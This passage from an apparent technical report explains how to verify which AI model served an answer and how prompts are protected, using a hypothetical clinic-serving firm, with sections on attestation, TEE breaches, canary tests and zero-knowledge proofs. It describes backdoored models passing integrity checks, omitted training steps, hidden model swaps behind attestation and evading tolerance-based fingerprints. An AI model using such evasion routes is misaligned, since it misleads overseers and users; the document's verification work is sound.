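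One compiler flag turns off the merged operation. When Liu and Tsai used it, all four compression types they tested gave identical files on both kinds of processor, and the loss of quality was too small to distinguish from zero. Recording the program's version and this flag would therefore be a very small burden on publishers. Accepting approximate matches instead would be risky, because a targeted edit to the weights passed as ordinary rounding in Liu and Tsai's tests.

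Fernhill faces this problem if the laboratory evaluated the full-precision model and Fernhill serves a compressed one. The simplest solution is for the laboratory to evaluate the compressed file. Otherwise, Fernhill has to publish enough detail for someone else to repeat the conversion exactly.

### Three records that pass every check

A model with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a rare trigger. If the publisher of Fernhill's base model trained a backdoor into it and then signed the weights, the signature would be valid and the hash would match. The record might also be true, because a dataset's hash does not reveal that some of its examples are poisoned. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks can't rule out backdoors. Repeating a conversion doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because a correct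 conversion of a malicious model is also malicious.

Provenance can still make a backdoor easier to find and contain. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) mentions a detection method that works less well without the base model's weights. To use it fully, an investigator has to know which base model to compare. Once somebody finds the backdoor, provenance records also show which other models descend from that base. OpenSSF is developing GUAC, a tool that can search records for such connections.

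In 2023, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets, found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% and had licence error rates above 50%. If Fernhill copies a wrong label into its record and signs it, the signature proves that Fernhill made the statement, but not that the label is correct. A hash of the dataset can't reveal the error either, because two identical files can have different legal histories if only one uploader had permission.

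A verifier can check part of a claim that a dataset is permissively licensed by looking for the licence text and copyright notice that permissive licences require. Jewitt and colleagues found both in only 2.3% of datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences. Even when both are present, the verifier must trace the data back to its owners to check whether the uploader had the right to grant the licence.

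A record can look complete even if it omits a training step. Suppose Fernhill trained its adapter on the declared letters, then trained it for one more night on letters from a clinic that had refused permission, and left that night's training out of the record. The record would still contain the real base model, a real dataset and the correct hash of the final weights.

Linking the records can expose some omissions. If the record for each stage lists the hashes of its input and output, the output hash of one stage must match the input hash of the next, so a missing record leaves a gap. OpenSSF is working on a single file for all the statements about a model. Maruseac notes that in an early proposal, with one signed statement per line, someone could delete a line. A signature over the complete list would reveal the deletion, but not a step that Fernhill never recorded.

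The weights contain some independent evidence of a model's origin. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a test that distinguished a model's descendants, including fine-tuned and compressed ones, from models that other developers had trained independently. Fernhill's adapted model would probably pass as a descendant of its declared base whether or not it had the extra night of training. According to the paper, a score that agrees with the documentation doesn't prove provenance. To test whether the declared steps produce these weights, a verifier needs re-execution or a cryptographic proof of the training.

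### Shared pipelines and shared keys

A signature shows that a person or program was able to use a key. When many people's code runs in the signing pipeline, the signature is much weaker evidence of who made the artefact and whether they intended to.

In May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a widely used software project. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attackers got their code into the project's legitimate release process through storage which that process shared with a less trusted job. The packages' provenance records had valid signatures and named the correct source repository and build process, so a check for the expected builder would have passed. SLSA's maintainers say that a platform with level 3 isolation would have prevented the attack, and that an alert for packages published by failed jobs could have caught it within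 minutes.

The security group Unit 42 describes an attack from the following month that isolation would not have been enough to stop. The attacker took over a Red Hat employee's account, inserted malicious code into the source and let the normal pipeline build it. The provenance was accurate, because the pipeline had built those packages from that source. Accurate records are still useful after such an attack. Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, reports that they helped responders work out what had happened in an attack on the Ultralytics package.

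A training cluster has similar shared parts, including stored datasets, compiled GPU programs and saved training states. Maruseac mentions an intern who sabotaged another intern's run by altering a saved state that the job then restarted from. A record of such a run could list the right data, code and settings even though the weights came partly from the altered file. Fernhill can guard against this by having a separate system hash each state as the job saves it and checking that hash before every restart.

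Suppose the cloud operator signs a training record at the end of every job. If Fernhill's code can access the signing key, the operator's signature is no better evidence than Fernhill's own claim. If all tenants' jobs can access the same key, another tenant could sign a false record in Fernhill's name. Once such a key leaks, clinics have reason to doubt every record that depends on it, including the accurate ones. Giving each job its own short-lived key limits how many records a leak puts in doubt.

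A well-protected key doesn't ensure that the operator observed the facts it signs. The operator can measure how long the job ran and hash the files it read, but it can't tell from this whether patients agreed to the use of their letters. If Fernhill entered that in the form, it is still Fernhill's claim, even with the operator's signature. SLSA's level 3 addresses this by requiring the platform to generate or verify every field itself. The clinics then have to trust the operator instead of Fernhill, unless the hardware can sign a statement that the operator can't forge.

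## Hardware attestation and isolation between tenants

Remote attestation can produce such a statement. A chip holds a private key that the cloud operator can't read, and uses it to sign a record of the software that the machine has loaded. Providers usually combine this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the operator can't normally read or change. The combination, known as confidential computing, matters most for Fernhill's privacy claim, because nobody can tell from an answer whether the prompt was copied.

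### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose a clinic wants to know what software is running on Fernhill's server before it sends a prompt. The evidence begins to accumulate when the server starts, in a process called measured boot. Each piece of software hashes the next one before running it and adds the result to a special register:

r ← H(r ∥ H(next piece)).

The register starts at zero, and software can change it only through this formula. Once the firmware, the operating system and the inference server have loaded, the register holds a hash that depends on all three and on the order in which they loaded. Changing one byte of the operating system would change the final value, and no later program could restore the expected value without breaking the hash function. Nothing measures the first piece of code, so the clinic has to trust the chip's maker for that code.

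The clinic now sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The hardware returns a signed report containing the register's value, the challenge and a public key that the protected software generated. On Intel's TDX, a TEE for servers, signing takes two steps. The processor first attaches an authentication code to the report, and a separate Intel program on the same machine then checks the code and signs the report so that outsiders can verify it (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026, *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*).

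The clinic checks that the chip's maker certified the signing key, that the report contains the clinic's challenge, and that the register's value matches a build it trusts. The challenge prevents an operator from reusing an old report. The clinic encrypts its prompt with the public key, and only the software identified in the report can decrypt it, so an operator can't obtain a report from a server running the trusted build and then have a different server read the prompt. A keyserver could use the same checks to protect other secrets, such as the key to Fernhill's encrypted weights, which it would release only to a server whose report passes.

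The clinic needs a trusted build's hash to recognise it. A name is not enough, because servers often fetch software by a tag such as "latest", and NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) points out that two machines can run different code under identical tags. The clinic can't tell from the hash alone what the code does, so somebody has to link the hash to source code that people can read. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes services that publish their source code along with the hash of the finished build. An auditor can compare that hash with the one in the attestation report, and public logs of old reports let people check later what ran on a given day.

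A valid report establishes that a genuine chip loaded software with the hash in the report, and that this software holds the private key matching the report's public key. It doesn't establish that the software is correct, or that nobody has taken control of it since it loaded. It also covers only what the machine measured. If the server loads Fernhill's adapter an hour after starting, the report won't cover the adapter unless the server hashes the adapter and adds the hash to a register.

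Each report also covers only one machine. If Fernhill's 256 GPUs are in 32 servers, 31 good reports provide no evidence about the last server. Supporting the absence claim would require accounting for every machine, including any that never sent a report.

### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, under a program called a hypervisor. The hypervisor can ordinarily read all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this by encrypting the memory of a protected virtual machine with keys that the hypervisor can't use. Intel's earlier SGX protects part of a single program instead. Protecting a whole virtual machine is more convenient because existing software can run in it with few changes, but everything inside it belongs to the trusted computing base.

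Fernhill's model runs on GPUs, so prompts have to leave the processor's protected memory. NVIDIA's GPUs have a confidential computing mode to protect them, and NVIDIA's drivers secure the connection between the two chips. The clinic needs an attestation report on each chip and evidence that both worked on its request. Daniel Kang's team audited six TEE-based inference systems and identified nine recurring kinds of failure. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) reports that verification could pass even if the system ran the wrong model, nobody had checked the generation settings, or there was no evidence that the processor and the GPU had taken part in the same inference.

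Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which accompanies a joint report with the security company Pattern Labs, outlines a design for accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) that don't fully support confidential computing. Most of the inference server is untrusted. The only part that handles decrypted data is a small program called the loader, which runs in a separate virtual machine. The loader decrypts a prompt, passes it to the accelerator and returns an encrypted answer. It looks like an accelerator to the rest of the server, so engineers can change the other software often without affecting confidentiality.

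The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, whose signature shows that several engineers have reviewed the code. A security chip, the trusted platform module (TPM), measures each stage of the loader's boot. A keyserver checks these measurements and releases the decryption keys only if the loader is running the expected code with debugging turned off.

The prompt is readable at two points in this design, the loader and the API server that turns the text into tokens. Anthropic considers the API server equally important but describes only the inference side. It also relies on its compute providers for physical security and the hypervisor, because the features needed to share encrypted memory with an accelerator are not yet well established. The design therefore offers little protection against a dishonest cloud operator.

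Whoever runs the keyserver decides which software counts as trusted. Anthropic is exploring keyservers run by other parties, though it describes the whole project as early research. If Fernhill used a similar design, the outside laboratory could run the keyserver and refuse to release keys to any version it hadn't evaluated. That would support both the identity claim and the privacy claim.

### Tying an output to the code that produced it

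Attestation normally records what a virtual machine contained when it started. Suppose Fernhill's machine contains both the evaluated model and a cheaper one, with a program that chooses between them for each request. The attestation report is the same whichever model answers. An attacker who exploited a bug could also overwrite an answer without changing the report.

EVOLVE, Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, adds evidence about each request. The developer compiles the models with a modified compiler, which sends all writes to memory through a small monitor except those to a function's own temporary variables, which lie in a separate part of memory. The compiler also redirects indirect calls, whose destination the program computes only at run time. The monitor is part of the virtual machine's firmware, so the attestation report covers it.

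The verifier sends an input, a challenge and the name of the model it wants. The monitor lets only that model's code, and shared library code working for it, write to the output area. It keeps four flags recording that the model started, that it finished, that no forbidden write occurred and that no forbidden call occurred. At the end, the hardware signs the input, the output, the flags and the challenge together. The verifier accepts the output only if all four flags equal 1. Chantasantitam and colleagues say in one passage that a write to the output by the wrong model is blocked, and in another that it is allowed but flagged. Either way, a flag drops to 0, so the verifier would reject the result.

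The monitor's decisions rest on small functions that the team proved correct in F*, a language for machine-checked proofs. One of these functions determines whether a memory address a lies in any of n protected ranges. It must return true if and only if

start[j] ≤ a < end[j] for some j < n.

The proof rules out false matches and missed matches for every address and every list of ranges. It covers only these functions, so the rest of the monitor, the modified compiler and the tools that turn the proved functions into machine code stay in the trusted computing base.

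The team tested EVOLVE with decision trees and small neural networks on an Intel server.

| Cost relative to the same program without EVOLVE | Decision trees | Small neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per request, including the hardware report (average) | 1.07 times | 2.13 times |
| Running the model alone (range) | No measurable increase to 2.78 times | 1.19 to 6.95 times |
| Building the program (range) | 1.15 to 1.17 times | 1.17 to 1.18 times |

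Each monitored write takes about half a microsecond, so the slowdown is greatest for networks that do little arithmetic between writes. No request was delayed by more than 1.9 milliseconds.

However, the largest of these models took up only 29 MB, while Fernhill's 7 billion weights take up 14 GB at 16 bits each. EVOLVE also runs only on CPUs. Its monitor can't observe writes made by a GPU, and NVIDIA's drivers need an operating-system kernel, which the current design doesn't support. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial of service and side channels, which are leaks through effects such as timing or power use.

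The flags also show which code wrote the output, so a mistake in the authorised model's own code would go undetected. Checking the output itself requires re-execution or a cryptographic proof.

### What sharing adds

A confidential virtual machine separates Fernhill from the cloud operator's other tenants, but all of Fernhill's clinics send their prompts into the same virtual machine. Fifty tenants using adapters on one base model can also share a single protected environment. Memory encryption doesn't separate customers inside that environment, so the inference software has to separate them.

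That software can fail by exposing leftover data. Suppose a server reserves space in its KV cache for 1,000 tokens. One clinic's request fills 800 places, and the next clinic's request fills the first 300. If a bug makes the model read 400 places for the second request, the last 100 still hold results from the first clinic's prompt. Kang notes that such an error can affect a later customer's answer even when every memory access is valid, so a tool that looks only for invalid accesses would miss it. Clearing the cache between customers prevents this leak, but the server then can't reuse it for follow-up questions.

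A shared cache can also leak information through timing. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server can reuse the stored results and answer the second one sooner, so the response time may reveal whether somebody else recently sent that text. Kang cites research on this kind of prompt leakage. Giving each clinic its own cache closes this channel, but the server must then repeat work on any standard text that the clinics' prompts share. Hardware also has side channels, through which one program can learn something about another's activity without reading its memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite five studies from 2024 and 2025 of such channels in Intel's TEEs.

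On a shared server, the processor, the network card and the controller that lets an operator restart the machine remotely all run firmware below the operating system. A change to this firmware can remain after the tenant who was using the server at the time has left. In October 2026 NVIDIA and the firmware security company Eclypsium demonstrated the risk to AI. According to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), a compromise of the infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it. Measured boot can reveal altered firmware, but only in components that the machine measures and whose expected hashes the verifier knows. Fernhill's tenancy agreement could require the operator to check or reinstall the firmware before handing over a server.

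Physical access is harder to deal with, because the cloud operator owns the building. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack in which someone who controls the server and has a device fitted to its memory can make protected software accept old encrypted data as current. Encryption hides what is in memory but doesn't by itself show that the contents are up to date. The attack also works on Intel's Scalable SGX.

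An outsider couldn't easily carry out such an attack, and doing it on thousands of servers would be hard to hide. But Fernhill promises that no other party sees the prompts, and of those parties, the operator has the most opportunity to attack. A clinic that distrusts the operator would also need evidence about the building, such as inspections or seals on the servers.

### Protected services that leaked anyway

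Three cases that became known in November 2026 involved services that sell private inference based on TEEs. None of the cases required an attacker to break the hardware.

An attacker could read inference requests at Phala. Miller reports that the affected server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and that the attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. The server had hardware protection but wasn't using it properly. An open-source developer had already reported similar problems, with Phala's production traffic passing through software left in a bypass mode.

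At NEAR AI, the weakness was inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). An attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source inference program the company was using, to run code on one server. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the attacker could have observed requests on that server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 agents that ran outside the TEE. The company explains that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the TEE. An attestation report from that server could still have been accurate, because the server had loaded the published software, which contained the flaw.

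Venice, which resells other providers' private inference, advertised end-to-end encryption. The clinic in our example would take this to mean that no server between it and the TEE could read anything. But the key for encrypting the answers travelled outside the encrypted part of the request, so anyone who controlled Venice's servers could have substituted their own key and read the answers.

All three depended on details that an auditor could in principle have examined, and volunteers did examine some of them. From August, reviewers at teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, noted that some of the inference program's controls had no password, but they missed the two further flaws that made this exploitable. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, covered the relevant Venice code without finding the problem. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, from 2025,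 and of no bounty programme that covers it. Publishing the code makes an audit possible, but a clinic still has to ask who audited it and what they checked.

### Testing a promise to keep nothing

Many providers promise zero data retention (ZDR), meaning they don't routinely store prompts or answers after processing a request. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports a large test of such promises by the security company Dragos. Dragos's researchers put canary tokens, which are unique pieces of bait, into two million prompts and watched for anyone using them. Each prompt contained its own web address and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the anoni.net community's digest of the findings. If someone tried a key, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from.

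The test ran from July to November 2026 and found signs of breaches at three providers. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that none of the providers knew until Dragos contacted them, and that the earliest breach dated to mid-July. At one provider, attackers took every test prompt sent during several short periods and tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, some of the stolen prompts were marked ZDR. The researchers also found resellers who could read customers' prompts by turning on request logs.

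Even without a break-in, some prompts reached systems the customer hadn't expected. According to the anoni.net digest, the system of a Chinese laboratory it doesn't name extracted web addresses from about two thirds of the test requests marked as zero data retention (ZDR) or as not for data collection. The AI company MiniMax said on 24 November that its security system had logged web addresses from forwarded requests, including ZDR requests, and automatically opened some of them. It said it had since turned the system off for the affected forwarding routes and deleted the addresses. According to Kang, the software company Notion disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a zero-retention contract.

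OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many inference providers, responded on 22 November. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. Some withdrawals were precautions, so the number doesn't show how many endpoints leaked. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. It now requires validation before restoring an endpoint's status, and is adapting the canary method for continuous use.

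A canary test can't confirm that a provider has kept its promise, because it detects only people who use the bait. If a thief takes 300 test prompts and has a 1% chance of using the bait in each, the formula for random checks gives about a 95% chance of detecting the theft. But if a provider stores every prompt and never uses the bait keys, the test finds nothing, however many prompts the researchers send. Fernhill's clinics could still run such a test cheaply, and a single use of the bait would be strong evidence that somebody had read a prompt.

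The findings also show that the privacy claim needs precise wording, because Fernhill might keep no prompts itself while a gateway, a security log or a supplier does. The anoni.net digest points out that each company on the route can see the whole prompt and answer. To support the claim, Fernhill would have to list every system that handles readable text and get evidence about each one.

### Proving a retention rule in code

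Attestation can show a client, such as a clinic, which software receives its prompt, and a proof about that software can show what it can do with the prompt. Kang's project Confine combines the two. The proof covers a particular build, the hardware's report identifies the build that loaded, and the client checks that the two builds match before sending anything private.

The project's first system, Verity, is an inference service designed for verification that runs Qwen3-0.6B. Its proofs establish that a successful response depends only on the approved model and the current request, and that it returns through the requesting client's encrypted channel. Because a proof about the code covers all executions, it can establish that a response is independent of other customers' prompts, which a runtime monitor can't enforce directly. Such a proof would also rule out the leftover cache entries described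 above.

The second system, Bastion, uses the unmodified source code of an existing program, llama2.c. Kang and collaborators at Intrinsic Technologies proved that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files. It can write its output only to one private pipe, a channel to another program. The proof holds for any weights that fit the layout of Llama-2-7B, a model about the size of Fernhill's. Fernhill could therefore retrain such a model without a new retention proof.

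Neither proof removes the need to trust the hardware. Bastion's proof also doesn't extend past the pipe, so the program at the other end could save the answer, and a gateway could copy the prompt before it arrives. Scaling up would be difficult too. Qwen3-0.6B has less than a tenth as many weights as Fernhill's model, and llama2.c is a short, simple program without the batching and GPU code that make commercial servers fast. Proving the same rule for SGLang or vLLM would take much more work, and their developers change them often. Even so, retention is a promising place to use formal proofs, because "this program cannot write to a file" is far easier to specify than "this model gives no harmful advice".

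### A smaller trusted base

In these examples, developers tried to keep the critical code small. EVOLVE's monitor adds only 10.9 KB to the virtual machine's firmware, and Anthropic's loader performs a few simple jobs. Reviewing all of the code behind a guarantee, or proving it correct, is more realistic when there is less of it. Anthropic suggests that accelerators with their own root of trust, a built-in component that can sign measurements, would also considerably reduce what must be trusted in its design.

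*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, applies the same idea to a whole building. It proposes purpose-built data centres that protect trained models from the most capable state attackers. Strict partitions would divide the systems inside, and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, would restrict what can flow between them. The designers would leave out unneeded features and use formal methods for the most important components, including the protocols that carry data across partitions. A proof about such a protocol is more useful when the hardware offers no other way for data to get out.

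RAND argues that operators could build these centres now with proven technologies, and recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes. The centres are meant to keep attackers out, so an outside verifier would still need a way to confirm that the operator had built and run the centre as designed. Because the centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

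Fernhill would struggle with these limits because it serves clinics over the internet and has to update its software. It could still put the code that decrypts prompts into one small program with no access to storage, and update the rest of its service freely.

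## Showing that a response came from the declared model

Hardware attestation can support Fernhill's identity claim, but the clinics then have to trust the chip's maker and anyone with physical access to the server. The clinics can avoid some of that trust by checking the computation behind an answer. The simplest check is to send the same prompt to a trusted copy of the model and compare the two answers, but on a shared server this would often reject answers that did come from the declared model.

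### How other customers' requests change an answer

To save time, servers add up long sums in a different order for small and large batches, which changes the rounding. Suppose each entry of a matrix product is a sum of 4,096 terms. A large batch has enough entries to keep every part of the GPU busy, so each part can add up whole sums. A single request has far fewer entries, so the software may cut each sum into four pieces of 1,024 terms, have different parts of the GPU add them at the same time, and combine the four results.

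Cankaya (2026) measured how batch size affects results in vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. In prefill, the matrix has one row for every token of every prompt in the batch. Once prompts exceeded about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer changed the results, because the software used the same method for all matrices that large. In generation, the matrix has one row per request, so batch size continued to matter. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical results, but these matches became rarer as the text grew.

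A clinic could therefore get a different letter because two other clinics sent requests at the same moment. Servers also usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a provider can then claim to have drawn any token whose probability isn't zero. Fernhill can prevent this by declaring a seed, a number that determines all the program's random choices. The rounding differences remain, so a verifier has to tolerate them, reproduce them, or use a kind of arithmetic that doesn't round.

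### Fingerprints of internal activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing its answer. They differ much more between models than between two honest runs of the same model, so they are a good basis for a check that tolerates small differences. But they take up a lot of space. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal state for each token is 4,096 numbers, so at two bytes per number, 32 tokens take 262 KB.

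*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 258 bytes by keeping only the largest activations and encoding their positions and values together as a polynomial. Suppose the two largest activations are 12 at position 3 and 20 at position 7. The polynomial P(i) = 6 + 2i gives 12 at i = 3 and 20 at i = 7, so the server only has to store the coefficients 6 and 2. Storing more activations takes a polynomial of higher degree. A verifier runs the declared model on the same text, finds the largest activations, and compares each one with the value of P at its position. If a different model processed the text, its largest activations would usually be at other positions, and the values wouldn't match.

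TOPLOC is a locality-sensitive hash, so similar activations give similar fingerprints and the verifier can choose how large a difference to accept. An ordinary hash wouldn't work because a difference in one digit of the activations would change the entire hash. Checking is also faster than generating, because the verifier already has the complete answer and can process all the tokens at once, as in prefill.

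Ong and colleagues tested whether the fingerprints revealed changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and whether honest work still passed on other types of GPU and with the additions in a different order. Every verdict was correct. A matching fingerprint is therefore strong evidence against a careless substitution, such as serving a cheaper model to save money, but weaker evidence against an operator who designs a change to stay within the tolerance. It also shows only that the declared model processed the text. To show that the model wrote it, the verifier has to check that each token was one the model would have chosen.

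Pal and colleagues measured the gap between the noise in honest runs and the effect of a real change. They recorded models' scores for possible next tokens on 50,000 three-token sequences and summed the absolute differences between runs.

| Compared with the original model | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different batch sizes (largest difference) | 4 | 11 |
| After one step of further training (smallest difference) | 471 | 1,090 |
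| Compressed to 8 bits (smallest difference) | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Another model of the same family (smallest difference) | 329,096 | 643,719 |

They recommend a threshold of 15 to 20, which separates the first row from all the others. Even one extra training step on one example was easy to detect, so Fernhill couldn't secretly retrain its adapter overnight and still pass such a test.

In Pal and colleagues' protocol, the user hides three extra tokens at random places in an encrypted prompt and compares the model's scores for them with a table that a trusted party prepared in advance. The model's settings keep the extra tokens from affecting the real prompt. The user needs no GPU, but the provider has to run the model on a prompt it can't read, which takes a lot of computation. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden tokens cover only part of the computation, so the check can miss dishonest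 work on the rest of the prompt.

### Re-executing an answer exactly

A verifier who can reproduce every bit doesn't need a tolerance. Developers can make this possible by rewriting the server's kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. These batch-invariant kernels are somewhat slower, because the software can no longer choose the fastest order for each batch.

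Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Cankaya puts the loss of throughput from Thinking Machines' kernels at about 20%, but mentions that DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the kernels it wrote for its V4 models. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for verifiable inference, gives a slowdown of 58–98% for Verde, a system in which several providers run the same request and at least one must be honest. That figure is for 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, and Verde's operations also have to give the same result on different hardware. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much Fernhill would slow down if its verifier could rent the same type of GPU.

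Cankaya's method, published in June 2026, records what determined the order of additions, without changing the kernels. The GPU type, software versions, number format, kernel choice and how the server splits each layer among GPUs rarely change, so the operator can record them once. Batch size changes constantly, but logging it adds only one whole number per forward pass. The verifier sets up a matching server, runs each pass at the recorded batch size, and compares the results.

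With all these conditions fixed, Cankaya found no difference between runs, usually on texts of about 10,000 tokens. A100 GPUs at two cloud companies also gave identical results. Results differed only for a few compressed models that used a kernel in which parallel parts of the chip add to the same number in whatever order they finish. For one of these models, switching to another kernel removed the differences.

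The content of the other requests in a batch never affected the result in these tests. If this holds generally, a verifier on a shared server needs to know how many requests were in the batch but doesn't need other customers' prompts. It could fill the other places with arbitrary text. Some mixture-of-experts servers may be an exception. *DiFR* notes that other requests can influence which sub-networks a token uses.

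A verifier might not have access to the right GPUs, so Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the arithmetic of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. The program copies the order in which each chip adds products and the point at which the chip drops extra digits. For exponentials, it uses a 4 GB table of the hardware's output for every possible 32-bit input. Most tests covered single parts of Qwen 3 4B, but Cankaya also checked a full forward pass through all 36 layers. Imitating a GPU is presumably slow, so it suits occasional checks better than routine ones.

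Exact re-execution also checks more than the weights. In Cankaya's tests, a major software library update changed the model's internal values by 1–5%, so a mismatch could reveal that Fernhill had changed its serving software after the evaluation. But the verifier has to see the weights, the prompt and the answer. If Fernhill stored every prompt in case of an audit, it would break its own privacy claim. A clinic could instead keep its prompts and answers and give a few of them to the laboratory.

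### How a forward pass becomes a proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets a clinic check an answer without seeing Fernhill's weights or repeating the calculation. The prover rewrites the model's calculation in a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers with exact addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For example, the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a field if p is a prime and results wrap around after p − 1. If p = 97, then 50 + 60 = 13. Real systems use much larger fields, with numbers of 31 to 256 bits according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Field arithmetic involves no rounding, so the order of additions doesn't affect the result. But the prover must first convert the model's weights and activations to whole numbers, as in quantization.

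Most of a forward pass is matrix multiplication, which many systems prove with the sumcheck protocol. Suppose two activations are 3 and 5, the matching weights are 2 and 4, and the prover claims that 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The formula A(x) = 3 + 2x gives the activations at x = 0 and x = 1, and B(x) = 2 + 2x gives the weights. Their product is

g(x) = (3 + 2x)(2 + 2x) = 6 + 10x + 4x²,

so the claim becomes g(0) + g(1) = 26.

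The prover sends g, and the verifier checks that 6 + 20 = 26. To check that g is the product of A and B, the verifier picks a random x, say 7, and compares g(7) with A(7) × B(7). Both equal 272, which is 78 in the field with p = 97. A prover who claimed a total of 27 would have to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree for at most two values of x, so the false claim would pass with probability at most 2/97. In a field of realistic size, that probability is negligible.

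Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 (2¹²) terms takes 12 rounds. The verifier can check a whole matrix product by running this procedure once on a random combination of its entries.

The verifier can't accept the prover's values for A(7) and B(7) without checking them, so the prover commits to the weights and activations before learning the random x. This kind of commitment lets the prover later reveal the value at a single point and show that it agrees with the committed data.

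Functions such as exponentials are hard to express through addition and multiplication. The two parties therefore agree on a table of valid inputs and outputs for these functions, and the prover shows that every input-output pair used in the calculation appears in the table.

A provider commits to its weights once and to the intermediate values for each request. The clinic already knows its prompt and the answer, and the proof also gives it hashes and values at random points. A zero-knowledge system masks those values with random numbers so that they reveal nothing about the weights. Without the masks, each proof leaks a little information about the weights. *Sable* (2026), which describes a system for models with public weights, doesn't use masks in its main proof and calculates that about 20,000 such proofs would expose a secret model.

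The verifier doesn't have to be online while the prover works. The prover can derive the random numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far, and anyone can check the finished proof later. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a zkSNARK.

Proving is much slower than inference because chip makers build GPUs for fast arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while a proof needs exact arithmetic on larger ones. The prover also has to account for every activation and every table lookup, and much of this data may not fit in the GPU's memory at once.

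### What current systems can prove

In February 2026 Pal and colleagues described the best zero-knowledge proofs of language-model inference as thousands of times slower than inference. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that zkLLM, a leading system, needed 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Proving a whole answer that way would require proving another pass for each new token.

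In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) avoid the repeated passes by waiting until the answer is complete and then proving that the whole sequence is correct. Their system proved about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, which they say is 20 to 60 times as fast as earlier work. Splitting the job among several machines raised the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute. Checking a proof took 1 to 3.7 seconds. But the versions of GPT-2 and Gemma 3 they tested have only 124 million and 270 million weights, less than a twentieth as many as Fernhill's model.

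*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) adapts DeepProve's code to a model with 70 billion weights by proving only part of each run. The provider divides the forward pass into 163 chunks and commits to the values that pass between them. It then proves the first and last chunks and three others drawn at random. This took 1,259 seconds on a server with 2 TB of memory and no GPU. The verifier checked the proof in 46 seconds without the weights.

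This shortcut makes detection weak. A single false chunk has a 3 in 161 chance, about 1.9%, of being drawn. Drawing 20 random chunks instead of three would raise that to only 12.4%. Over 160 independent audits, a lasting fault would be caught with 95% probability, but one altered letter might be audited only once. As with training records, the draw has to come from outside the provider, after the commitments are final. Lim and Yong's software supports this, although their performance tests didn't use it.

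Proving time depends mostly on the size of the model, so proving several customers' requests together saves time. For a model with 1.1 billion weights, Lim and Yong proved 12 requests in a single proof in 182 seconds. Twelve separate proofs would have taken 6.5 times as long. However, all 12 requests in the shared proof depend on the same random draw.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) reduce the work further in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The provider commits to every intermediate value and reveals only a few, along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. Their method offers a weaker guarantee than a full proof because its soundness depends on statistical differences between models, which they confirmed for image classifiers and Llama-2-7B.

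Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves the full computation for a much larger model. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion for each token, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about 9 seconds. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for the same number of tokens.

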